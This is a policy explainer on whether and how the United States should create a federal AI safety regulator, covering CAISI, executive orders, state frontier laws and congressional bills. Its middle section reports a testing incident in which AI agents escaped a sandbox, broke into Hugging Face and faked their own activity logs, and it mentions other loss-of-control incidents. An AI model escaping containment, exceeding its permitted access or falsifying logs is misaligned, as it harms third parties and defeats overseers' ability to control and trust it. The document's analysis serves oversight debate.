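# A federal agency for AI safety enforcement in the United States: staffing, civil penalties and criminal referral

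## What does a federal safety regulator do, and who oversees AI in the United States today?

A federal safety regulator is an agency that writes and enforces safety rules for an industry, using powers granted by Congress. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses and inspects nuclear power plants. The Federal Aviation Administration does similar work for aircraft and airlines, and the Mine Safety and Health Administration does so for mines. The United States has no such agency for frontier models (the most capable AI models) or for the frontier developers that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Several bills from 2025 and 2026 would create one. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, would cover general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

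As of early December 2026, the federal government has a testing office that developers work with voluntarily, a presidential order that set up voluntary review of some models before release, and a one-page accord between the president and six companies.

### From statute to prosecution

Federal enforcement happens in steps, and at each one somebody makes a decision that somebody else can object to. Suppose a developer is testing a new model when it gets out of its test environment and breaks into another company's servers. Engineers notice on a Monday, and the developer tells the government three weeks later.

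The delay breaks a federal AI safety law only if Congress has passed one that requires such reports and names an office to receive them, because an agency has only the powers that a statute gives it. The president must also sign the bill, or Congress must override a veto. Companies can lobby against the bill and, once it is law, ask a court to strike it down as unconstitutional. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is part of the Commerce Department. Its slides for a government workshop in May, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), define incident reporting as a formal notification to a "designated government body or authority". No federal statute designates such a body for frontier AI.

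Statutes rarely settle the details. Suppose a statute requires developers to report "serious incidents" but leaves the agency to decide what counts as serious and how fast the report must arrive. The agency does this by issuing a rule, also called a regulation. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, it normally publishes a proposal, takes public comments, and then issues a final text with its reasons. If the final rule sets a deadline of 72 hours, that deadline binds every developer the statute covers, much as if Congress had written it. A developer that thinks 72 hours is unreasonable, or that the agency has read too much into the statute, can sue to have the rule thrown out. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges decide for themselves what the statute means and no longer defer to the agency's reading. Congress can also repeal the rule.

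A voluntary standard can read much like a binding rule, but it has no legal force. NIST has published key practices for incident readiness and response in AI training and evaluation, and a developer that ignores them breaks no law. Voluntary standards do sometimes gain legal weight. An agency can copy one into a rule, a customer can require it in a contract, and a court may treat it as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

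Next, the agency has to find out whether companies are following the rules. Reports from the companies are the cheapest source, and the date a report arrives shows whether it was late. For what companies leave out, agencies rely on inspections, subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) and employees who come forward. If a company refuses a subpoena or turns an inspector away, the agency usually has to ask a judge for an order or a warrant.

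In the invented case, agency staff send the developer a notice of violation, the developer responds, and a more senior official decides whether the violation stands. The developer might argue that its engineers did not understand until the third week what they had seen on that Monday, which matters a good deal if the reporting period starts at discovery. If the argument fails, the agency can order the developer to file a full report and fix the procedure that caused it to miss the deadline. The developer can contest the order, in many schemes first before a hearing officer inside the agency and then in federal court.

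The agency may also seek a civil penalty, which is a fine for breaking a law or rule and doesn't require a criminal conviction. The agency usually has to show only that the violation more likely than not took place. Congress sets the maximum penalty by statute. Some statutes let the agency impose the fine itself, subject to appeal, while others require it to go to court. A second 2024 Supreme Court decision has put in doubt some of agencies' power to impose fines themselves.

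Criminal enforcement, unlike civil enforcement, is meant to punish, with prison if necessary. The government must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, and for most crimes it must also prove mens rea, the state of mind the law requires, such as acting knowingly or willfully. A regulator does not ordinarily bring criminal cases. If its staff suspect a crime, they make a criminal referral, a request that the Justice Department investigate or prosecute, and prosecutors can decline. Three weeks of confusion would almost certainly remain a civil matter. But if an executive had told the engineers to keep quiet and then signed a report with a false date of discovery, the agency could refer the case, because knowingly lying to a federal agency is already a crime.

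### CAISI, the testing office

Congress has not taken the first step for frontier AI, so the later steps cannot begin. The office closest to the subject is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It began under President Biden in 2023 as the U.S. AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced plans to turn it into CAISI, according to NIST (2025), and the department kept it within NIST. By November 2026, NIST's web page for the office carried a third name, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. NIST still uses both CAISI and CAISSI, and CAISI is more familiar.

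The page describes the office as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing commercial systems. Its staff write guidelines, help industry develop voluntary standards, and sign voluntary agreements with developers. They lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, mainly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. They also assess foreign systems, including for hidden backdoors, and recently assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Finally, they represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. Some people would like the office to become a regulator itself, which makes this last duty an odd one.

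Nothing on the list gives CAISI the power to demand a document, enter a building, issue a binding rule or fine anyone. It depends on developers' consent for access to their models. On May 5, 2026, the administration announced that several leading developers had agreed to let CAISI see frontier models before release, according to a client alert from the accounting firm EY. Such agreements can lead to real testing, which is most of what a safety regulator's technical staff would need to know how to do. In the invented case, though, the developer could refuse to answer CAISI's questions about the break-in.

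### Executive Order 14409 and the framework nobody has published

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that is strikingly good at hacking, and the White House began work on a response. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. An executive order directs officials in the executive branch. It can put a new duty on a private company only if the Constitution or a statute gives the president that power.

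*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, gave a group of departments 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency uses the classified process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", and help choose those partners. The partners receive the model early, so general release may come later.

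The order is narrower than the bills in Congress. Designation depends on cyber capability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but is mediocre at hacking would seem to fall outside it. The order is also milder than an earlier draft, which would have given the government up to 90 days, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026). The final text disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". That disclaimer conceded little because Trump could not lawfully have created a licensing scheme without an existing statute or a new one from Congress, as an article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, points out.

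The order's criminal section directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing laws on computer crime, identity fraud and wire fraud. The order creates no offense for a developer that tests carelessly or reports late.

The framework was due on August 1. The White House met the deadline but would not disclose the contents, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It remained unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article for the legal site Lawfare, called the arrangement a de facto licensing system, meaning one that operates without a licensing law.

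Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, had made the case at more length in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. His argument rests on a sequence of events. On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, described the action as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, while Conner says it took both models away from the public. Two weeks later, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners and said it was doing so at the government's request. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. Conner concludes that once companies have watched a competitor lose its product, a program is voluntary in name only.

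The White House disputes this. An official told CNBC in July that it does not approve private companies' AI releases. But the same report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), cites two people familiar with the matter who said officials were deciding which companies could have the newest models. Conner concedes that the action against Mythos "may have been legitimate" and that another administration might have done the same.

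The sequence shows that the government influenced at least two releases, but not that every developer now needs permission. Outsiders cannot settle that question while the framework is secret. The procedure also differs from a regulator's. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refuses a license, the applicant can read the standard it failed, ask for a hearing and go to court. OpenAI had only a request and the recent example of Anthropic. Export controls are law and carry penalties, but it is doubtful that they reach this far. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog treats them as a strained fit, partly because in May 2025 the administration rescinded the rule that would have put model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, on the control list.

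### The accord of September 29, 2026

By September the public had learned of several incidents in which AI models hacked outside systems during testing. Trump responded on September 29 by signing a one-page accord at the White House with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, the president of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX. The companies promised "robust internal controls", an independent outside auditor to assess them, and a board committee at each company to evaluate the auditors' reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Some of the companies already had some of these measures in place.

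Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally binding. In the invented case, an outside auditor might notice that the developer's incident procedure had failed and report this to the developer's own board. None of the steps that Rugaber and colleagues describe would send the finding to a government office, and a board that did nothing would face no fine. The signers wrote that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while the White House adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

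A few days later, Trump named four officials to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", headed by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Its senior members give the group influence inside the government, but it has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so it cannot make rules for companies or punish them on its own.

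The group's name comes from an executive order that Trump signed on the same day as the accord, telling agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Some agencies still used the old term on December 6, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition of the new term, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). If Congress ever wrote that definition into a safety statute, it would help determine which companies the statute covers.

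### The position in Congress

As of early December 2026, Congress had not enacted a bill to create an AI safety agency. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the broadest bipartisan attempt, the Great American AI Act, as a discussion draft on June 4. It would establish CAISI in statute, give it a role in overseeing outside audits, and require large developers to report safety incidents. It would also preempt, or override, state laws on AI model development for three years. According to Akin Gump, a House Democratic commission on AI would not support the draft, and the Republican majority leader, Steve Scalise, favored broader preemption. Members introduced the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act over the summer. All pending bills lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

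Democrats won both chambers of the next Congress in November. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, lists 256 House seats for Democrats and 169 for Republicans, and 55 Senate seats to 44. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Trump, who remains president until January 2029, promised on the day of the accord never to "stifle the growth" of the technology. A contested bill to create an agency would therefore need votes from some Republican senators, plus either Trump's signature or many more Republican votes in both chambers.

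WilmerHale expects the new congressional majorities to use hearings and subpoenas early in 2027 to ask how developers test their models before release, and how leadership and staff changes have affected CAISI's capacity and independence.

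## Is a standing agency needed, or would courts, states and voluntary testing do?

A congressional hearing can embarrass an AI developer, but it doesn't give anyone the power to inspect the company. Whether that power is worth creating depends on how well existing arrangements work when something goes wrong. The best test of those arrangements so far came in July 2026.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

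To measure accurately how well its models could hack, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. It kept the models in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside link was an internal service that fetched software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved through OpenAI's network until they reached a machine with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently looking for information about the test they were taking.

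About 700 agents (AI systems that act with little human direction) took part in the intrusion over roughly two and a half days, according to a state complaint summarized in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face noticed and stopped it before OpenAI had connected the intrusion to its own test. The agents got into five customer datasets but injured nobody, and the absence of injuries mattered legally.

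California had the only state frontier AI law in force. Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The law firm O'Melveny lists four kinds. Three require death, injury or the harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth, a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, seems closer to this case because OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. But the law excludes safety evaluations, and OpenAI was running one. On August 10 an official from the emergency office told a state hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. SB 53 also sets no standard for sandbox security and instead holds companies to safety commitments they write themselves.

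The first outside investigation took place on OpenAI's terms. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at the company, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They state that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. Their inquiry covered only June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. Mission Local reported that they also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had handled the problem. METR has since called for investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

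Members of Congress demanded records from OpenAI and got little, but California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, got further. His office served a subpoena on September 30 and sued on November 16, alleging unfair business practices and a public nuisance. The complaint asks for civil penalties, the surrender of profits and court orders to change how the company works. The state alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

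OpenAI's spokesman replied that California's suit singles out one company over a problem that every major laboratory has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). That may well be true, since Anthropic and Meta disclosed their own incidents over the summer, but it is also a fairly good argument for rules that cover every developer.

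### What an agency would add

Lawsuits usually come after the harm. California sued six months after the irregular activity in May, a delay that was tolerable because the damage was five datasets. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, which no court can undo. A judge can order a company to stop something dangerous before anyone gets hurt, but only if someone outside the company knows about it and persuades the judge.

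Outsiders mostly don't know about incidents at AI companies. If the complaint's figures are correct, the public had heard of about a third of the incidents that OpenAI acknowledged to a state with subpoena power. The public learned from Reuters, not from OpenAI, that the company's agents had hijacked a German website in May. An agency with a right to inspect logs would not have to negotiate which dates it could examine.

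Companies can also easily drop voluntary promises. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain red lines, KQED reported. Companies can have good reasons to revise a safety policy, but without a regulator they don't have to convince anyone that the reasons are good.

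Voluntary federal testing did not fill the gap, partly because it focuses on release. The administration had just approved the broad launch of GPT-5.6 when a version of it took part in the break-in, which began on July 9 according to reports cited by The Decoder. The break-in started during the developer's own test, and a pre-release review does not cover such tests.

Still, it is far from certain that an agency would have prevented the break-in. SB 53's exception for evaluations is easy to understand, because testers provoke bad behavior on purpose, and a duty to report every instance could overwhelm the receiving office and discourage testing. Federal officials writing a first rule in 2025 might easily have made the same exception. The stronger argument for an agency is that it could correct the mistake by issuing a new rule, while California has to pass another bill. An agency could also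 have sent its own investigators in July without waiting for an invitation.

### The case against a new regulator

In its National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, published in March 2026, the White House told Congress to "not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI". It preferred existing agencies that each know one sector, along with standards led by industry, as Zweifel-Keegan explains in *A view from DC*. This makes sense for most uses of AI. The Food and Drug Administration knows more about medical devices than a general AI regulator would, and the agencies that regulate lending can oversee a bank's lending software. But a model being tested in a laboratory belongs to no sector, and no sector agency has the job of checking OpenAI's sandboxes.

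Congress could avoid the framework's objection to a new body by strengthening an existing one. The Great American AI Act, the bipartisan House draft from June, would give CAISI $100 million a year and let the Commerce Department write rules. The White House might object to that too if its real concern is the rules.

A more general worry is that regulators are slow. Writing a federal rule often takes more than a year, and developers release new models every few months. A rule written for outdated models can waste money or, worse, lock in a poor safety method. But statutes are usually slower to update than rules. SB 53 had been in force for about seven months when an incident of the kind its supporters feared fell outside its definitions. A regulator can also open an investigation or ask a question without writing a new rule.

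Another risk is capture, the tendency of an agency to serve the industry it regulates. Agencies depend on companies for information and often for staff, and the pool of experts in frontier AI is tiny. For example, the notes to *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of SB 53 by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), record that three contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives incident reports. Conflict-of-interest rules can help, but they make recruitment harder. Industry has influence even without an agency. California's legislators softened SB 53 after companies objected to an earlier bill, and under a voluntary system the developer chooses its own investigators.

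The risk of politicization is harder to answer. A president who controls an AI agency could delay a disfavored company's model or go easy on a friend's, using legal powers that today's officials lack. Supporters can point out that the present system already allows something similar, since the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's models in June without a published safety standard. A statute that required written criteria, reasons for decisions and a right of appeal to a court would make favoritism easier to challenge. Favoritism would still be possible, though, and a badly designed agency could be worse than none.

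In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) expect AI to be transformative, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on raw capability. They urge institutional reform and call societal resilience the most neglected defense against AI's risks. The break-in offers them some support, because the defense that worked was Hugging Face's own. On this view, money and talent might do more good in hospitals and water utilities than in a new agency monitoring a few laboratories.

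That is a good reason not to devote all resources to the laboratories, but it is a weak argument against an agency. A small water utility doesn't have the skilled engineers that an AI company like Hugging Face has. Utilities would also defend themselves better if they knew what kinds of attacks AI models were attempting in tests, and the developers have that information. A competent regulator could be one of the reformed institutions.

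The most developed alternative is a draft statute by Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI. In *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, Ball argues that tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful harm, suits a fast-changing technology better than "static regulations or licensure". Judges can apply a general duty of reasonable care to new developments as they arise, so nobody has to predict the right safety method in advance.

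The draft would cover developers that spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over the previous three years. Each would have to publish a safety framework with thresholds for dangerous capabilities, planned safeguards, and criteria for stopping training or deployment. The framework would also name the responsible executives and explain how the company handles serious incidents. Ball's alternative therefore includes a regulator, but an existing one with a narrow task. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, would enforce the developers' duties and could write rules about them.

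Had the draft been in force in July, outsiders would have had a document to compare with OpenAI's conduct. Its definition of a critical incident includes loss of control that causes property loss, which might well cover the break-in. But the draft sets no reporting deadline. It asks each company to describe its "external-reporting commitments", so a company can limit its obligations by committing to little. Transparency also works best when somebody can check what companies publish, and the draft doesn't provide for inspections.

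### Three state laws and their enforcers

SB 53 is a weaker successor to SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down, and its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, believes it would have covered the break-in. Newsom signed SB 53 in 2025, and New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. Illinois is the first state to also require yearly audits by an independent third party, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Of the three laws, only New York's creates a new office with power to write rules, according to the law firm Wiley's client alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) and the published terms of the other two laws.

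| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; audits from 2028 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Required outside audit | No | No | Yes, annually |
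| Enforcer | Attorney general | New office in the Department of Financial Services, and attorney general | Attorney general |

Private citizens can do little to enforce these laws. New York and Illinois expressly bar private suits, while California lets whistleblowers sue over retaliation, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Enforcement therefore depends on a few public lawyers and the information that reaches them.

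Singer and colleagues defend SB 53 as a way to gather evidence while nobody knows which rules would work. Companies design and publish their own safety practices, and the government checks their claims, but this checking is weak. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on news reports, whistleblowers or the attorney general's suspicions. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

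In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors, one of which requires a state registry of them by 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, supported both new laws and asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" national requirements. It has also asked California to strengthen SB 53, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

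A state can do a good deal, and Bonta's investigation seems to have produced more information than Congress's letters. But a state lacks the reach of a federal agency. It cannot easily use classified intelligence about a model's capabilities, and a developer could move some of its testing out of state.

### Tort law and the Federal Trade Commission

In 1984 the economist Steven Shavell set out when tort liability works better than regulation. Liability works better when companies understand their risks much better than a regulator would, as frontier developers surely do. It works poorly when the harm could exceed what a company can pay, because the company then has too little reason to prevent the worst cases. It also fails when victims can't trace the harm to whoever caused it. A catastrophe that began with a frontier model could have both problems, so the case for relying on liability weakens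 as the possible harm grows.

Courts are already dealing with lawsuits over smaller harms. In June Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT, with claims that include negligence and strict liability (liability without proof of carelessness), according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site. At least eight states had sued the company over its chatbot by the time California filed in November. Those earlier cases involve a product that people used and say hurt them, while California's is about testing. A judge will have to decide whether risky experiments inside a company can amount to a public nuisance, which may take years. Even if California won, the ruling would bind only OpenAI, although other developers would certainly read it.

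The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices in almost any industry. If a developer misled the public about its safeguards, the commission could demand documents and bring a case similar to California's. Its settlements have often required companies to accept years of outside security assessments, so it has some experience with supervision. But it usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of the general ban, and it has no routine presence inside AI laboratories. A deception case also requires a misleading statement or omission, so it is harder to bring against developers that promise less.

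### Should federal law replace state law or set a floor?

The Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law, so Congress can decide how much states may regulate. It can preempt their rules, making the federal standard the only one, or set a minimum that every developer must meet while leaving states free to demand more.

Supporters of preemption argue that a company trains one model for the whole country and should not have to satisfy dozens of legislatures. Ball's draft warns of a "patchwork" that would weigh most on startups, and the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, made a similar complaint about California's auditor laws. The complaint is weaker for frontier safety than for AI in general, because the three state laws share most of their structure. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*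 (2026) calls them "essentially a national framework". A developer that reports within 72 hours can meet the usual deadline in all three states. The complaint will get stronger if twenty more states pass laws with their own definitions.

Defenders of state authority reply that the states have acted while Congress has not. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That November, 36 state attorneys general opposed another attempt to block such laws, according to the California Attorney General's Office. States can also serve as a backup. If Congress preempted their laws and a later president understaffed the federal agency, nobody would be left to enforce the rules.

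The Great American AI Act's three-year preemption clause is narrower than the moratorium because it covers only laws aimed at model development. States could still regulate how people use AI, and laws that apply to everyone would remain in force. The clause would affect the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws most, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. California's suit against OpenAI might survive because the state relies on general laws about business practices and nuisance. A court would still have to decide where development ends and use begins, and that boundary is unclear for a law that requires changes to a model before release.

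In exchange, large developers would face outside audits every six months, more often than Illinois requires. The draft's definition of a critical incident doesn't require actual harm, so it may cover some events that SB 53 does not, though it drops the category for deceptive models. The first audits could come as late as a year after enactment, so if preemption began at once, developers could go much of that year without audits under either system.

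A floor would avoid this gap but would create some duplicate paperwork. New York's new office can already approve federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reporting, according to the law firm Davis Polk. That would reduce the duplication by letting a developer follow one reporting procedure while the rest of the state's law stayed in place.

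## Where in the government would it sit, and who would control it?

Most proposals in Congress would put an AI safety body in the Commerce Department, where CAISI already tests models. They disagree more about how its head would be chosen. Some would require Senate confirmation, while others would let the Commerce secretary choose.

| Proposal | Host | Head | Who appoints the head | Rulemaking power |
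|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 5616, December 2024 | New office in Commerce | Under secretary | President, with Senate consent | Yes, first rules within a year |
| S. 2938, September 2025 (reused in Senator Blackburn's 2026 draft) | Energy Department | Energy secretary | President, with Senate consent | Mainly testing; the secretary sends Congress a plan for permanent oversight |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | CAISI, in Commerce | Director | Commerce secretary | Yes, through the Commerce Department |
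| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), July 2026, and Representative Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Commerce | July: under secretary. November: assistant secretary | July: Commerce secretary. November: president, with Senate consent | July text: yes, first rules within 180 days |
| Senate negotiators' draft, September 2026 | Commerce | Commerce secretary | President, with Senate consent | Still under negotiation |
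| Senator Cantwell's framework, October 2026 | NIST, in Commerce | NIST director | President, with Senate consent | Yes, enforceable standards |

### What the bills would create

The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* is the oldest of these proposals and sets out its office's organization most completely. Mitt Romney, then a Republican senator from Utah, and four colleagues introduced it in December 2024, about two weeks before that Congress ended and the bill lapsed. It would have created an AI Safety Review Office led by a Senate-confirmed under secretary with experience in national security. Eight other agencies, including the Energy Department and the National Security Agency, would each have lent the office at least one employee for a year or more. The office would have checked models for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks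 before release, but could not have required tests for anything else.

A developer that failed the review could have appealed to the Commerce secretary, who would have had 90 days to confirm or change the decision "as the Secretary considers appropriate". The bill listed no grounds for changing it. A cabinet member whose main job is to help American business would therefore have made the department's final decision.

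Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, chose the Energy Department. Under their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), the energy secretary would run a testing program that developers of advanced models must join, then send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, reused the program in a much broader draft AI bill in 2026.

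The department's attraction is its national laboratories, which design nuclear weapons, own some of the world's fastest computers, and employ scientists with security clearances who can judge whether a model's answer about a weapon would actually help someone build it. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, also wants the laboratories to test the most powerful models, according to *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026). But a weapons scientist has no special knowledge of how an AI company should contain its agents, or how soon it should report an escape. The department also isn't a neutral judge of the industry, because it works with leading developers on its own program to speed up science with AI.

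The leading House proposal as of June 2026, the draft Great American AI Act, would make CAISI permanent and have the Commerce secretary appoint its director, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. CAISI would keep its current work and also license independent verification organizations (IVOs), the private auditors that large developers would have to hire. Companies that now treat CAISI as a helpful testing partner might become more guarded if it also supervised their auditors.

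Two narrower bills would also write the center into law. The House Science Committee approved Representative Jay Obernolte's version on June 25, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Under the committee's substitute text (2026), the Commerce secretary would appoint the director through an under secretary. A Senate bill by Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, co-sponsored by Maria Cantwell, would have the center develop voluntary testing standards, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

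Obernolte and Trahan took a different approach in July. Their *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), sponsored by three Democrats and three Republicans, doesn't mention CAISI and gives most of the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The position's only legal basis is one line in the definitions section, which defines the under secretary as an official "who shall be appointed by the Secretary". The act doesn't set up an office under this official or list qualifications for the job.

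The bill gives the under secretary large powers but says little about the position. The under secretary would write the minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, receive their incident reports, and license the IVOs. The Commerce secretary would keep the power to issue emergency orders, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act*. The under secretary could also raise, but not lower, the computing and spending thresholds that determine which developers the law covers. This limit is odd because the same section requires the under secretary to take account of more efficient algorithms, which let developers build dangerous models with less computing.

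The FRONTIER Act's deadlines look unrealistic. Romney's bill allowed 180 days just to open the office and a year to issue regulations. The FRONTIER Act allows 180 days for three sets of rules, and in that time the government would have to find an under secretary, hire staff and take all three sets through public comment. Developers would have to publish their frameworks within a year of enactment, whether or not the rules were ready. If the rules were six months late, companies would be writing their frameworks without knowing the minimum requirements.

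Trahan's revision of November 19 fixes part of this. It would create an Office of AI Security led by a Senate-confirmed assistant secretary. On the same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of a rival bipartisan bill, the SAFE AI Act. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, allow civil penalties, create an emergency power to stop dangerous models, and let states adopt stronger rules. The sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), doesn't name an agency to hold these powers. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text.

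The Senate has put less in writing. In September the majority leader, John Thune, was negotiating with Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Their draft would give developers a duty of care, a legal obligation to design products to prevent catastrophic risks, Rozen reported. The government could block some unsafe models, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators also discussed letting the Commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). That would not require a new agency, but the secretary would need staff able to evaluate the proof. The talks had stalled by September 29, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

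Cantwell published her own principles on October 7. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), NIST would write enforceable standards, and developers could not release a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that it met them. A committee aide told Roll Call that later negotiations would settle the enforcement mechanism. Another body might be a better enforcer than NIST, because companies share data with NIST partly on the understanding that it won't punish them. Democrats have since won the Senate, so Cantwell may well chair the committee in January, and her preference for NIST could matter more than the details of bills that are about to lapse.

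The FTC is the main candidate outside Commerce and Energy. A Senate measure from September would have it enforce disclosure rules for certain AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). A few years ago, the FTC's independence from the president would have been a strong argument for choosing it.

### Can Congress protect the head from dismissal?

An official who fears dismissal may hesitate to publish a bad test result about a company the president likes. For most of a century, Congress dealt with this problem by creating independent commissions, whose members the president could fire only "for cause", such as misconduct or neglect of duty. The FTC and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission follow this model, each with five seats, staggered terms, and no more than three members from the same party.

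The model rested on a 1935 Supreme Court decision, *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*. President Franklin Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey from the FTC over policy differences, and after Humphrey died his executor sued for the lost salary. The Court sided with the executor, reasoning that the FTC's work resembled a legislature's or a court's more than the president's, so Congress could limit the president's control over the commissioners.

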